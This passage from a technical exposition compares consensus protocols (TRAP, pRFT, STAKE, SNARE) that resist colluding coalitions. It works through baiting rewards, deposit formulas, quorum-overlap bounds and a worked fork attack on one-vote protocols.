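A baiter cannot write its proofs until it has seen certificates from both sides of the fork. Accountability guarantees only that this evidence will appear eventually, possibly after the theft. The baiter therefore withholds its commitment until both certificates arrive. If enough members do the same, the coalition cannot complete the fork without them.

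### How many members must betray the coalition

Suppose that m members withhold their support, leaving C − m. Each branch needs n − t0 votes, and the two branches divide the n − C honest participants between them. For both to succeed, the honest votes and the coalition's votes, which count once on each side, must satisfy

(n − C) + 2(C − m) ≥ 2(n − t0).

Solving for m gives m ≤ (C − n)/2 + t0. The smallest number of baiters that makes the fork impossible is therefore

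m = ⌊(k + t − n)/2 + t0⌋ + 1.

In the example, (45 − 100)/2 + 33 = 5.5, so m = 6. If five members withhold their support, the remaining 40 can still bring the two sides to 67 and 68 votes. If six do, the sides reach 66 and 67, and only one payment can go through. A coalition of 34 or 35 fails if one member defects, while a coalition of 49 fails only if at least eight do.

The larger side may still reach its quorum despite six baiters, so the protocol must keep it from deciding one payment while the other side settles on the opposite payment in step 5. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli argue that the vote on the reward involves too many honest participants to allow this. In the example, excluding 34 proven fraudsters leaves 66 voters, and the vote needs two thirds of them, or 44. At most 11 of those 44 can be undetected coalition members, so at least 33 are honest. That leaves at most 22 honest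 participants outside the vote, who together with the 39 loyal conspirators have only 61 votes, too few for a decision.

This leaves the case in which the larger side decides before anybody reveals the fraud. The smaller side has at most 27 honest participants, so at least six from the larger side must take part in the vote, and they could report their decision. But the published pseudocode has no step that makes the fixed rule respect such a decision, so a programmer would have to add one.

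### Secret commitments and late claims

If baiters published their proofs openly, other conspirators could copy them and claim the reward too. The Byzantine members could keep rational members loyal just by announcing in advance that they would respond to any betrayal this way. If all 45 members entered the draw, each would have a 1/45 chance of winning 33 deposits and would otherwise lose one, for an expected loss of about a quarter of a deposit.

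Encryption removes the threat, because a commitment looks the same whether it holds proofs or a hash. The coalition cannot tell which members have betrayed it until they reveal their keys, and by then the lists from step 2 show who committed in time. To enter the draw, a baiter needs its commitment to appear in at least t0 + 1 lists (34 in the example). Baiters reveal their keys only after they have seen enough lists to know that they qualify.

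A conspirator who tries to switch sides at that point cannot collect enough lists. At least 2(n − t0) − 2C = 44 honest participants have already received the baiters' commitments, so at most 11 might still list a new one. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli add the coalition's own 45 lists but subtract t0 = 33, which corresponds to ignoring the lists of proven fraudsters. The late claimant can therefore gather at most 11 + 45 − 33 = 23 of the 34 lists needed. This argument works when n > 2(k + t), which is one reason the limit is one half.

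The other term in the bound arises because the baiters' commitments must reach both sides of the fork. The proof therefore requires at least m rational members to take part in both branches. It guarantees n − t0 − (n + t)/2 of them, which is 9.5 in the example, well above six. Requiring this number to be at least m gives approximately n > 3k/2 + 3t. Byzantine members have a larger coefficient because a fork with more of them depends less on rational members, the only ones the protocol can tempt.

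Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh later argued that both conditions are stricter than necessary and extended the limit from one half to five ninths. They also pointed out that the original proof does not explicitly model conspirators who cheat within the reliable broadcasts, which is possible when the coalition exceeds the one third of participants that such broadcasts tolerate.

Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli considered other ways to hide the evidence. One is a submarine commitment, which conceals the proofs inside an ordinary-looking message. Byzantine members could routinely send such messages and open them only if somebody else betrayed the coalition. In TRAP, a commitment that contains proofs cannot also count towards the 67 matching hashes, so the fork loses a vote for each claim held in reserve. A coalition of 45 can spare five votes, but the deposit formula allows for five rival baiters. Zero-knowledge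 proofs, which show that somebody knows a fact without disclosing it, would not help either, because they would reveal that a betrayal was under way.

### The reward and the deposit

The reward in TRAP is

R = t0 · L.

This is the largest reward that the slashed deposits are certain to cover. A fork in the predecisions exposes at least t0 + 1 participants. One of them may be the winner, who keeps its deposit, so at least t0 deposits are slashed. In the example, 33 slashed deposits pay for a reward of 33 deposits, and honest participants contribute nothing.

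A larger reward would make fraud profitable. With R = 40L, 34 rational participants could stage a conspiracy, have one member expose it and make a joint profit of 7L at the expense of the honest participants. With R = 33L, they would only get their own money back. *Rational Agreement in the Presence of Crash Faults* (2021) calls an arrangement a strong baiting strategy if a purely rational coalition ends up collectively worse off than if it had followed the protocol, even when some of its members bait.

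The deposit must also be large enough to make betrayal more attractive than theft. Consider a rational member who knows that m − 1 others will bait. If it stays loyal, the fork succeeds and it receives G/k. If it baits, the fork fails and its expected payoff is

R/m − (m − 1)L/m = (t0 − m + 1)L/m.

Baiting is the better choice when this exceeds G/k, which gives the deposit condition

L/G > m / (k(t0 − m + 1)).

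For the coalition of 45, the right-hand side is 6/(30 × 28), or about 0.71 percent. If the fork would bring in 10 million dollars, each rational member's share is about 333,000 and the deposit must exceed about 71,400. With a deposit of 75,000, the reward is 2.475 million. A member who baits with five others expects to gain 350,000, which is 412,500 from the reward minus 62,500 for the risk to its deposit. If all 30 rational members bait, each still expects to gain 10,000, whereas a member who stays loyal loses its deposit of 75,000.

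If the protocol relied on slashing alone, the deposit would have to exceed 333,000 dollars even if confiscation were certain. Baiting reduces the required deposit by more than three quarters, because the winner collects many deposits instead of just saving its own. The 100 participants still have to lock up a total of 7.5 million dollars to protect 10 million.

Nobody knows k and t in advance, so a designer has to cover every combination within the bound. For n = 100, the table gives the largest number of rational members allowed at several values of t, and the deposit needed in each case.

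| Byzantine members t | Rational members k | Coalition | Baiters needed m | Deposit must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44 | 49 | 8 | 0.70% of G |
| 15 | 34 | 49 | 8 | 0.90% of G |
| 20 | 26 | 46 | 7 | 1.00% of G |
| 25 | 16 | 41 | 4 | 0.83% of G |
| 30 | 6 | 36 | 2 | 1.04% of G |
| 32 | 2 | 34 | 1 | 1.52% of G |

Small coalitions with few rational members are expensive to deter because each rational member gets a large share of the gain. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli consider the extreme case of one rational and t0 Byzantine members, and recommend a deposit slightly above G/t0, or 3.03 percent of G for n = 100. That coalition lies just outside their bound, since 1.5 + 99 = 100.5, which exceeds 100. The most expensive coalition to deter inside the bound is in the last row, so the recommended deposit is safe but about twice as large as necessary.

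The paper also reverses the calculation to find how many Byzantine participants a given deposit can handle in the smallest coalition that can fork, which has 34 members. The number is 30 if all 100 deposits add up to G, and 24 if they add up to a third of G.

The parable of the bribed general has the same half-participant problem as the recommended deposit. It has seven generals, two of them Byzantine and one open to bribery. The deposit formula works here because one baiter is enough and each general must deposit more than half of the bribe, so the reward of two deposits is larger than the bribe. But with k = 1 and t = 2, the bound requires n > 7.5, so seven generals are too few. The later limit of five ninths would include them.

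### Why the designers consider baiting necessary

In a punishment strategy, participants threaten to respond to deviation in a way that leaves the deviators worse off. A baiting strategy is a punishment strategy in which some of the punishers belong to the coalition and prefer punishing it to helping it. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli compare it to a lighter sentence for a criminal who helps the police catch the rest of the gang. They prove that no protocol can solve rational agreement unless it gives at least m rational members of the coalition a reason to help punish it.

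The proof starts from the requirement that the protocol be able to decide with only n − t0 participants, since otherwise t0 Byzantine participants could halt it forever by staying silent. Suppose the attacker delays all messages between two groups of honest participants while the coalition talks to both. In the example, the group of 27 receives messages only from its own members and the 45 conspirators, all of whom behave as if A's payment were the only one. As far as this group can tell, the other 28 have crashed. It has heard from 72 participants, more than the 67 it may wait for, so it has to decide on A's payment. The group of 28 decides on B's payment for the same reason.

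Changing the honest participants' program cannot prevent this, because each group sees exactly what it would see in a harmless run. The fork fails only if six or more conspirators refuse to take part. The protocol cannot rely on Byzantine members to refuse, so it must make refusing more profitable than taking part for the rational ones.

The theorem assumes that a successful fork pays a rational member more than agreement does. Some earlier work assumed instead that participants value agreement too much to ever want to sabotage it, an assumption called solution preference. Baiting is unnecessary under that assumption, and also when every conspirator is sure to pay a fine larger than its share of the proceeds from the fork.

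Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh include the fine explicitly in a version of the theorem for a larger quorum. Suppose a member can lose at most P through punishment and gains 1 from agreement. If punishment is the only deterrent, forking is profitable whenever the gain exceeds roughly k(P + 1). A fixed fine therefore cannot protect against every possible gain, and neither can a fixed deposit in TRAP, because the required deposit also grows in proportion to G. The practical advantages of baiting are that the deposit can be smaller and the coalition is punished before it has the money.

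The theorem requires enough members to prefer betrayal, but their incentive does not have to come from encrypted commitments or a draw with a single winner.

### One decision or many

A coalition of only rational participants has no reason to attack TRAP, since betrayal would leave its members collectively no better off. Byzantine members may still start an attack, but their deposits then help pay the baiter. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli expect that many Byzantine participants would not bother to attack if doing so only gave their money to others and harmed no one else, although by definition a Byzantine participant may attack anyway.

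Rational participants can earn more from a failed attack than from ordinary agreement. In the example with 10 million dollars at stake, each of six baiters expects 350,000, while ordinary agreement pays far less. TRAP therefore encourages rational participants to join a conspiracy that Byzantine members have started and to help create conflicting predecisions. It protects the final decision and the honest participants' money, but it does not always make ordinary voting the most profitable behavior.

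The deposit condition also depends on what members expect of one another. When m = 1, any rational member can stop the fork alone, but when m = 6, a member who expects nobody else to bait cannot. *Towards Rational Consensus in Honest Majority* (Srivastava and Gujar, 2024) describes a rival equilibrium, for repeated decisions, in which nobody baits.

Naderi and Gramoli (2026), in *STAKE*, also object that TRAP settles only one decision, whereas a blockchain makes one for every block. Participants learn from earlier rounds, so an equilibrium in one round may not hold over many. Their protocol keeps the predecisions, proofs of fraud and hidden commitments, and still needs six betrayers against the coalition of 45. But it divides the slashed money equally among all valid betrayers instead of drawing a winner, because under partial synchrony nobody can reliably tell who reported the fraud first.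 It also bars betrayers from the voting committee for a fixed number of rounds, so they cannot immediately join another attack.

Naderi and Gramoli prove that their protocol is robust against coalitions of up to two thirds, with fewer than one third of the participants Byzantine. The required deposits are strikingly small. Let s be a participant's deposit, ℓ the money it has available to spend, and p the probability that an attempt to cut off one group of honest participants succeeds. If the attackers can use their loot for bribes, the condition is

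s/ℓ > p².

With p = 0.1, a participant that can spend 1,000 dollars needs a deposit of just over 10 dollars. With p = 0.001 and no bribes, Naderi and Gramoli calculate that 500 dollars can secure transfers of a billion dollars.

These figures depend on the attacker usually failing to divide the network. The proofs assume that p times the number of attempts per block stays below about 1.1, and the examples set p at 0.1 or less. TRAP's formula does not reduce the deposit to account for failed attempts, because its attacker can delay messages between the two groups for as long as the fork requires. If such an attacker always succeeded, p would be 1, and STAKE's formula would require a deposit larger than all the money the participant can spend.

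## pRFT: the objection to rewarded betrayal, and a protocol without it

Srivastava and Gujar argue that when a ledger makes one decision after another, TRAP's conspirators may do better by never betraying each other. Their protocol, pRFT (practical Rational Fault Tolerance), pays no rewards and relies on honest participants to collect the proofs of fraud. Like TRAP, it withstands coalitions of just under half of the participants, but it allows fewer than a quarter of all participants to be Byzantine, while TRAP allows fewer than a third.

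### What rational participants want

Srivastava and Gujar consider motives other than theft. A trader might profit if a rival's payment fails to reach the ledger in time, and somebody who has bet against a currency might profit if its ledger stops. They define four types of rational participant by what each type receives in each state of the ledger, where α is a positive amount:

| Type | Ledger halts | Ledger runs but censors | Ledger forks | Ledger runs normally |
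|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −α | −α | −α | 0 |
| 1 | −α | −α | α | 0 |
| 2 | −α | α | α | 0 |
| 3 | α | α | α | 0 |

Type 1 corresponds to the thieves in TRAP. Type 0 participants do not want to attack, but they may skip work to save effort, like the committee members who vote without checking. When types are mixed, the analysis treats all rational participants as the highest type present, so one participant who profits from a halt puts the whole group in type 3.

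In each round, a rational participant can follow the protocol, stay silent or sign two conflicting messages. It can lose its deposit only for signing conflicting messages. It values a payoff r rounds away at δ^r times its size, where the discount factor δ is between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.9, a payment of 100 dollars in the next round is worth 90 dollars now.

### Silence leaves no evidence

Srivastava and Gujar prove two impossibility results for coalitions of at least one third but less than half of the participants, under partial synchrony.

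The result for type 3 concerns halting. Suppose 40 of 100 participants form a coalition and the quorum is 67. If all 40 stay silent, only 60 votes remain and the ledger stops, which gives each rational member α instead of 0. Forty crashed machines would look the same. Nobody can therefore prove that a silent participant deserves to lose its deposit, so larger deposits do not help.

The proof assumes that the protocol always needs at least one vote from the coalition. Srivastava and Gujar infer this from the quorum being larger than half, but there may be enough honest participants to form a quorum alone. If a designer plans for only 10 Byzantine participants out of 100 and sets the quorum at 60, a coalition of 40 cannot halt the ledger. It can fork the ledger, but a fork leaves signatures that penalties can target. The argument holds whenever the coalition is larger than n − q. With 100 participants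 and a design bound of 33, the quorum has to be 67, so the argument covers every coalition of 34 or more.

Type 2 participants lose money if the ledger stops, so they stay silent more selectively. Participants take turns proposing blocks. Suppose the same coalition of 40 wants to keep a payment to merchant A off the ledger. Whenever an honest participant leads, all 40 stay silent until the round times out. When a coalition member leads, it proposes a valid block without the payment, and the honest participants vote for it. In 100 rounds, the ledger gains 40 blocks, none containing the payment, and no coalition member has signed anything contradictory. Encrypting transactions until their order is settled does not prevent this, because the coalition can reject every block from an honest leader and fill its own blocks with transactions it already knows.

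Such a coalition may be easy to assemble. *Rational Censorship Attack* (2025) analyzes a scheme in which one participant posts a contract on the blockchain itself, inviting the others to join an attack and declare how much voting power they hold. Joining and declaring truthfully is then a Nash equilibrium, and posting the contract is also rational.

Censorship is easier to limit in a synchronous network if rational participants care only about money. In *Playing the SMR Game with Existential Honesty*, Avarikioti, Sofikitis and Stefo (2026) study a ledger with no honest voters, which for 100 participants means 33 Byzantine and 67 rational ones. The Byzantine participants can bribe the others to leave out a transaction, but the others would lose its fee. If 33 of the 67 signatures on a block are Byzantine, the attackers' rewards from that block can pay for censoring less than 33/67, or about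 49 percent, of the available fees. Beyond that, the attackers must spend a dollar of their own savings for each dollar of fees they censor. A customer can therefore get a payment through by offering a high enough fee. The scheme still needs one honest, non-voting machine that is always online to store the record.

### Why a coalition might never betray itself

For type 1, the question is whether baiting works. In the running example for TRAP, 15 Byzantine and 30 rational participants out of 100 try to steal 10 million dollars. Each deposit is 75,000 dollars, the reward is 33 deposits, and six members must bait to stop the fork. The payoff of each rational member depends on how many of the others bait:

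| Other members who bait | Payoff for staying loyal | Expected payoff for baiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 333,000 | 0 |
| 5 | 333,000 | 350,000 |
| 6 | −75,000 | 289,000 |
| 29 | −75,000 | 10,000 |

The first row follows Srivastava and Gujar, who assume that if a fork succeeds, its members keep their deposits and a betrayer who failed to stop it gets nothing.

A member who expects at least five others to bait should bait too, while one who expects fewer should stay loyal. The game therefore has one equilibrium in which all 30 members bait and another in which nobody does. Each member earns about 33 times as much in the second. Srivastava and Gujar call this second equilibrium a focal point, the economist Thomas Schelling's term for an equilibrium that stands out, so players expect one another to choose it. They argue that a protocol is only as secure as its worst equilibrium, since attackers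 will steer the game there.

Repetition makes loyalty more attractive still. Suppose the coalition forks the ledger in every round, and all its members abandon the collusion for good as soon as one of them baits. Game theorists call this plan a grim trigger. TRAP's encryption hides a betrayal only until the baiters reveal their keys, so the members know about it before the next round. If every fork succeeds and δ = 0.9, loyalty is worth

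333,000 / (1 − 0.9) = 3.33 million dollars

to each rational member. Baiting along with five others brings 350,000 once and nothing afterwards. It is the better choice only if δ is below about 0.05, which means that members hardly care about the next round.

Srivastava and Gujar state that forking is an equilibrium when

k > 2 + t0 − t.

In the example this is 30 > 20. The condition turns out to be the same as saying that one betrayer cannot stop the fork. With n = 3t0 + 1, TRAP's formula for the number of baiters needed becomes

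m = ⌊(k + t − t0 − 1)/2⌋ + 1,

which is at least 2 exactly when k + t ≥ t0 + 3, or k > 2 + t0 − t. For 100 participants, this means coalitions of 36 or more. For other values of n the condition is slightly too broad. With 101 participants, for instance, one betrayer can still stop a coalition of 36.

The published proof compares payoffs from a single fork and leaves out the threat to end the collusion. Including that threat could extend the objection to smaller coalitions. Suppose 14 Byzantine and 20 rational participants conspire, with deposits of 20,000 dollars each. A lone betrayer can stop this fork and earn 660,000, more than its 500,000 share of the loot. But if the coalition could fork in every round, loyalty would be worth 5 million at δ = 0.9, so the members would still have no reason to bait.

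### What TRAP's defenders can answer

A coalition probably could not keep forking. After a successful fork, the proofs of fraud eventually expose at least 34 of the 45 conspirators. If the protocol confiscates their deposits and expels them, the remaining 11 are too few to fork the ledger again, so the coalition receives a single payment instead of a continuing income. Users would also abandon a currency whose ledger forked in every round, so later forks would bring in less.

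But even if the conspirators can fork only once and lose their deposits, each still keeps 333,000 − 75,000 = 258,000 dollars, while a lone betrayer gets nothing. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli recommend a larger deposit when k and t are unknown, about 303,000 dollars here, which would leave each rational member with only 30,000. In a coalition with more than 33 rational members, that deposit exceeds each member's share of the loot, so forking loses money if confiscation is certain. In that case, however, slashing alone keeps the ledger safe.

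Another possible answer is that baiting is a dominant strategy. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli want it to be the best choice even when nobody else baits, but for m ≥ 2 their theorem applies only to a member who knows that m − 1 others will bait. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh make a similarly conditional claim for their later protocol, calling baiting "a strict best response once m-1 others bait". They do not discuss grim triggers.

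Neither paper explains why the first five betrayers should expect a sixth. The betrayers could coordinate privately, but each would have to trust people already taking part in a fraud. The encryption that stops others from copying a baiter's claim also makes it harder for baiters to show one another that they have committed.

### Honest participants as witnesses

pRFT avoids this problem by having honest participants look for the evidence. Its design bound is t0 = ⌈n/4⌉ − 1 and its quorum is n − t0, so with 100 participants t0 = 24 and the quorum is 76. Each round has a leader and four phases:

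1. **Propose.** The leader signs a block and sends it to everyone. The other participants check it and broadcast signed votes.
2. **Vote.** A participant that has received 76 votes for the same block broadcasts a signed commit message, with the votes attached.
3. **Commit.** A participant that has received 76 commit messages for the same block accepts it tentatively. It then broadcasts a reveal message containing those 76 signed commits.
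4. **Reveal.** Each participant compares the signatures in the reveal messages it receives. If at least 25 participants have signed conflicting messages, it broadcasts the proofs, the protocol burns the offenders' deposits, and the round ends without a final block. If it has 76 reveal messages and has found at most 24 offenders, it finalizes the block and broadcasts a final message.

A participant also finalizes the block if it receives final messages from more than half of all participants, because at least one of the senders must be honest. If a phase takes too long, or the leader has signed two different blocks, participants vote to abandon the round, and they move on to the next leader once there are 76 votes.

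A tentative block is like a predecision in TRAP, and a final block is like a decision. But pRFT's reveal messages carry the evidence to everyone during normal operation, so the protocol does not depend on a conspirator handing it over. Sending so many signatures requires a lot of communication. By Srivastava and Gujar's count, the number of messages grows with n³ and the amount of data with n⁴, as in Polygraph, the accountable protocol that TRAP's designers suggest. Doubling n, the number of participants, therefore multiplies the data by up to sixteen.

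Srivastava and Gujar prove that following pRFT is a dominant strategy for type 1 participants when t < n/4 and k + t < n/2. They use a weak form of dominance, in which following the protocol is never worse than deviating, whatever the other rational participants do.

### How much of the protection comes from the quorum

The paper presents this as a result about incentives, but a calculation that it does not spell out shows that the quorum alone prevents two conflicting blocks in the same round. By the overlap rule, two quorums of 76 out of 100 share at least

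2 × 76 − 100 = 52

participants. The coalition has at most 49 members, so at least three honest participants would have to sign for both blocks, which honest participants never do. If the coalition divides the other 51 participants into groups of 25 and 26 and votes on both sides, the two blocks get 74 and 75 votes, and neither reaches the quorum.

The same holds for other values of n. Two quorums overlap in at least n − 2t0 participants. This is more than half of all participants when t0 < n/4, while the coalition is smaller than half. The calculation does not involve payoffs or deposits, so it also applies to participants who want a fork whatever they would lose.

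Srivastava and Gujar's proof of dominance uses the same inequality, written as k + t + 2t0 < n, for the case in which network delays separate two groups of honest participants. The two groups cannot both reach a quorum, so a type 1 participant can never earn α from a fork and gets at most the 0 it receives in normal operation. An overlap of 52 would stop even a coalition of 51, but a coalition that large could send 51 false final messages, enough to make others finalize a block that no honest participant had finalized.

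The penalties discourage failed attempts, which can waste rounds. Without them, a type 1 participant could sign conflicting messages at no risk and hope that something went wrong. Burning deposits makes an attempt worse than compliance when the proofs of misconduct reach the other participants. However, participants broadcast these proofs only if they find at least 25 offenders, so someone who double-votes alone may lose nothing. This is one reason the paper's mathematical proof shows only that deviating is never better than complying.

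Because the dominance is weak, pRFT has another equilibrium. If 26 or more rational participants stay silent, the ledger stops, and none of them can restart it by returning alone. They all lose α, so they have no reason to choose this equilibrium, unlike the forking equilibrium in TRAP.

The calculation covers only conflicting blocks within one round. Srivastava and Gujar also argue that one honest participant cannot finalize a block while others abandon the round, since each outcome needs 76 participants. Their proof assumes that no honest participant counts towards both outcomes, but the published rules allow this. A participant could send its reveal message, run out of time waiting for the others, and then vote to abandon the round, without signing conflicting votes for a block. The rules do not say that the next leader must build on the tentative block, and without such a requirement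 a later round could produce a conflicting block.

Because the quorum is larger, a coalition of 25 can censor or halt the ledger if the rational participants are of type 2 or 3, compared with 34 in TRAP. The limit of one half applies only if the rational participants want the ledger to keep running. *CoBRA* (2025) puts the limit for quorum-based ledgers under partial synchrony at one third.

In the short 2024 conference version, Srivastava and Gujar keep the same bounds and leave open whether a protocol could tolerate between a quarter and a third Byzantine participants. Quorum overlap alone cannot provide that tolerance against coalitions of nearly half the participants. If a protocol is designed to tolerate 30 Byzantine participants out of 100, its quorum can be at most 70. Two such quorums may share only 40 participants, so the voting rule protects against coalitions of up to 39. Protection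 against larger coalitions would again depend on deposits or rewards.

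## The 60 percent bound: SNARE's extra voting round with an 80 percent quorum

A larger quorum lets pRFT prevent forks by coalitions of just under half of the participants, whatever their motives. SNARE, which Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh published in March 2026 as work in progress, extends this idea with a quorum of 80 percent and an additional round of voting, which prevent coalitions of up to about 60 percent from causing conflicting decisions. Participants have to lock up deposits only for protection against larger coalitions. The counting argument behind the 60 percent is sound, but the published pseudocode contains a shortcut that the argument does not cover and that 21 of 101 participants can use to fork the ledger.

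The examples below use SNARE's setting of n = 5f + 1 and q = 4f + 1, again with 101 participants and a quorum of 81.

### Why fast protocols promise only 20 percent

A classical protocol with n = 3f + 1 needs three message delays to decide. The leader proposes a block, the participants vote on it, and they vote again once they have seen a quorum. Several recent protocols, such as Minimmit and ChonkyBFT, save time by skipping the second vote. In tests with about 50 machines, mostly in Europe and the United States, the software built for *Orcaella* ordered a transaction in 257 milliseconds, compared with 339 for a similar three-delay protocol.

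Using a single vote saves time but lowers the design bound. It requires n to be at least 5f + 1, so a network of 101 participants is guaranteed to withstand only 20 Byzantine ones instead of 33. In *The Roundup* (2026), a newsletter from the Sei blockchain project, Sei Labs describes this as gaining speed by weakening the fault model.

zkSecurity's *Optimistic One-Vote-Round Finality in BFT Consensus*, a guide from a firm that audits blockchain software, explains where the lower bound comes from. Suppose an honest participant, Anna, has received 81 votes for merchant A's payment and accepted it, but nobody else has received enough of the votes. The others time out and move on to a new leader, who must not replace A's payment with a conflicting payment to merchant B. Each participant therefore sends a timeout message that includes the vote it cast. The new leader collects 81 of these messages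 and cannot wait for more, since the other 20 participants may never answer. If at least 41 of the 81 contain votes for the same payment, the leader must propose it again, and honest participants refuse to vote for anything else.

This works as long as no more than 20 participants lie. The 81 participants who voted for A's payment and the 81 who sent timeout messages have at least 61 members in common. If 20 of those 61 lie about their vote, 41 truthful reports remain, which is just enough for a majority, but if 21 lie, only 40 remain.

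*Orcaella* derives the general limit from the same two groups. A payment that somebody has accepted is sure of at least 2q − n − t truthful reports. A rival payment can get at most n − q + t, from the honest participants who did not vote for the accepted payment and the t who lie. The accepted payment is safe if

2q − n − t > n − q + t.

With the largest quorum that t silent participants cannot block, q = n − t, this becomes n > 5t.

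### Twenty-one participants and two rounds

A coalition of 21 can therefore fork a single-vote protocol, although two quorums in one round would overlap in 61 participants. The attack starts in a round led by a coalition member:

1. The leader signs both payments. It shows A's payment to 60 of the 80 honest participants and B's payment to the other 20.
2. The coalition adds its 21 votes to the 60 for A's payment, which makes 81. It lets only Anna receive all of them, and she accepts the payment.
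3. The round times out. The attacker delays messages so that the next leader's first 81 timeout messages come from 40 honest participants who voted for A's payment, 20 who voted for B's, and the 21 coalition members, who all report votes for B's payment. B's payment now has a majority of 41.
4. The next leader has to propose B's payment, even if that leader is honest. The 79 honest participants other than Anna vote for it, and the coalition brings the total to 100. Everyone except Anna accepts B's payment.

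A coalition of 20 fails at the third step. It needs 61 honest votes to complete the quorum for A's payment, and 41 of those voters must then appear among the 81 timeout messages.

The overlap rule does not prevent this attack because it applies only to votes in the same round. Fifty-nine honest participants voted for A's payment in the first round and for B's in the next without breaking a rule. They could not have known that Anna had already accepted A's payment.

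Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh sketch a simpler version in which all 80 honest participants vote for A's payment at first. The majority rule would stop this version, since any 81 timeout messages would include at least 60 honest votes for A's payment. A leader can get around the rule by splitting the honest vote, so their conclusion that 21 participants are enough still holds.

### A vote that nobody may change

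To fix this, SNARE treats the result of this process as a predecision, as TRAP does, and adds a finalization round before anyone hands over goods. After reaching a predecision, a participant broadcasts a signed report of it to everyone. It decides a payment only when it has received 81 matching reports. An honest participant sends one report per decision and never changes it, however many rounds of voting came before.

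Honest participants cannot report two different payments, so the overlap rule applies again. Any two sets of 81 reports share at least 61 senders, so a coalition needs at least 61 members to complete both sets. In the example, A's payment gets one honest report, from Anna, and 21 from the coalition. B's payment gets 79 honest reports and can get 21 more from the coalition. Only B's payment can reach 81, and Anna decides it too once the reports arrive.

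The coalition could try to bring more honest participants over to A's payment before the others turn to B's. But honest participants who have accepted A's payment do not later vote for B's, and B's payment needs 81 of the 101 votes to become a predecision, so at most 20 honest participants can be on A's side. A coalition of 60 would then bring A's payment to 80 reports, one short of the quorum. Additional rounds do not help the coalition. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh calculate that a coalition of 21 could create up to 21 conflicting predecisions, but all of them lead into the same finalization round, where at most one can succeed.

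The round adds one message delay, and voting on the next block can start in the meantime. A payment now takes three delays, the same as in a classical protocol, but with different protection:

| Protocol with 101 participants | Message delays | Largest coalition that cannot fork | Most silent participants it survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote, quorum 81 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Two votes, quorum 68 | 3 | 34 | 33 |
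| One vote and a finalization round, quorum 81 | 3 | 60 | 20 |

With one extra voting round, SNARE withstands coalitions three times as large as one-vote protocols do, but a classical protocol can reach the same numbers. Malkhi and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that running PBFT with a larger quorum gives more protection against forks. With 81 votes required at both stages, PBFT also withstands coalitions of 60 and up to 20 silent participants. SNARE adds a usable provisional result after two delays, called a predecision, which is safe against 20 conspirators. A shop selling coffee might accept a predecision, while a car dealer waits for the decision.

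Neu and colleagues had already shown in 2023 how to add such a round to any classical protocol. In their design, participants lock permanently on the record that the underlying protocol gives them, then vote once more. They never vote for a conflicting record, even if the underlying protocol later produces one. A user who waits for 80 percent of these votes is safe against coalitions of up to 60 percent. In earlier designs, a user could also wait for 80 percent, but participants could abandon a value based on a quorum of two thirds, which limited safety to 4/5 + 2/3 − 1, or about 47 percent.

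Neu and colleagues also tested their rule on Ethereum, whose software already ignores blocks that conflict with one it has finalized. This serves as the permanent lock, so users can adopt the stricter rule by changing only their own software. Across a million of Ethereum's time slots between March and July 2023, the extra vote added about 4.25 minutes on average to the normal wait for finality. Requiring more safety than the usual one third lengthened the wait only modestly further.

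### How many branches a larger coalition can create

With 61 members, a coalition can create two branches in the finalization round. To create more, it needs enough honest reports for each branch. Suppose it wants a branches. Its own C reports count on every branch, so each branch needs q − C honest ones, and the n − C honest participants can each support only one branch. The attack is possible if

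a(q − C) ≤ n − C,

which rearranges to

C ≥ ⌈(aq − n)/(a − 1)⌉.

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With n = 101 and q = 81, the fraction equals 81 − 20/(a − 1), so two branches need 61 members, three need 71, four need 75 and five need 76. As the number of branches grows, the requirement approaches 81 but never exceeds it.

| Coalition | Honest participants | Honest reports needed per branch | Most branches possible |
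|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 41 | 21 | 1 |
| 61 | 40 | 20 | 2 |
| 71 | 30 | 10 | 3 |
| 75 | 26 | 6 | 4 |
| 76 | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| 80 | 21 | 1 | 21 |
| 81 | 20 | 0 | no limit |

With 80 members, the coalition can give each of the 21 honest participants a separate branch of the ledger. The number of branches matters because the coalition can spend the same coin once on each.

Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh take the formula from earlier work on a blockchain called ZLB. *ZLB, a Blockchain Tolerating Colluding Majorities* (2020) describes a system that allows temporary forks, expels participants whose fraud it can prove, and then settles on one history. Its designers attacked their own software with coalitions of just under five ninths of the participants. By the formula, such a coalition could create up to three branches at the usual quorum of two thirds. With realistic network delays, the attackers could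 barely produce a single disagreement. Adding participants made it even harder, because messages between the attackers took longer and honest participants had more time to notice the double votes. The formula describes what a coalition could do if it fully controlled message delays, which is the right assumption for a guarantee but too pessimistic for predicting an ordinary attack.

### What the guarantee assumes about motives

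Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh prove two theorems about coalitions of up to 60. The structural theorem is that no two honest participants decide different payments. Its proof is the overlap rule and does not involve money, so the theorem applies equally to a thief, a saboteur who would pay to see the currency collapse, and a machine with faulty software.

The game-theoretic theorem states that the protocol is (k,t)-robust without deposits if k + t ≤ 60 and t ≤ 20. In the theorem's payoff model, a rational participant receives 1 if the participants reach agreement and can earn more only from a fork. A coalition of 60 cannot cause a fork, so its members cannot earn more than the 1 they receive by following the protocol.

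This theorem depends on what participants want. It no longer applies if somebody pays a member more than 1 to stop the ledger, as with the type 3 participants in pRFT, because deviating then becomes profitable. The structural theorem still applies, so the bribed member can stop the ledger but cannot double spend.

Even in the payoff model, the theorem shows only that deviating brings no gain. A rational participant who double-votes in a failed attack may end up just as well off as one who follows the rules. To discourage such attempts, Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh suggest rewarding proofs of fraud with transaction fees or newly issued currency, but the theorem assumes no such reward. If there are no deposits to confiscate, a rational participant could double-vote, have a partner report it, and split the reward. Expelling offenders would prevent this only if a place on the committee were worth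 more than their share of the reward.

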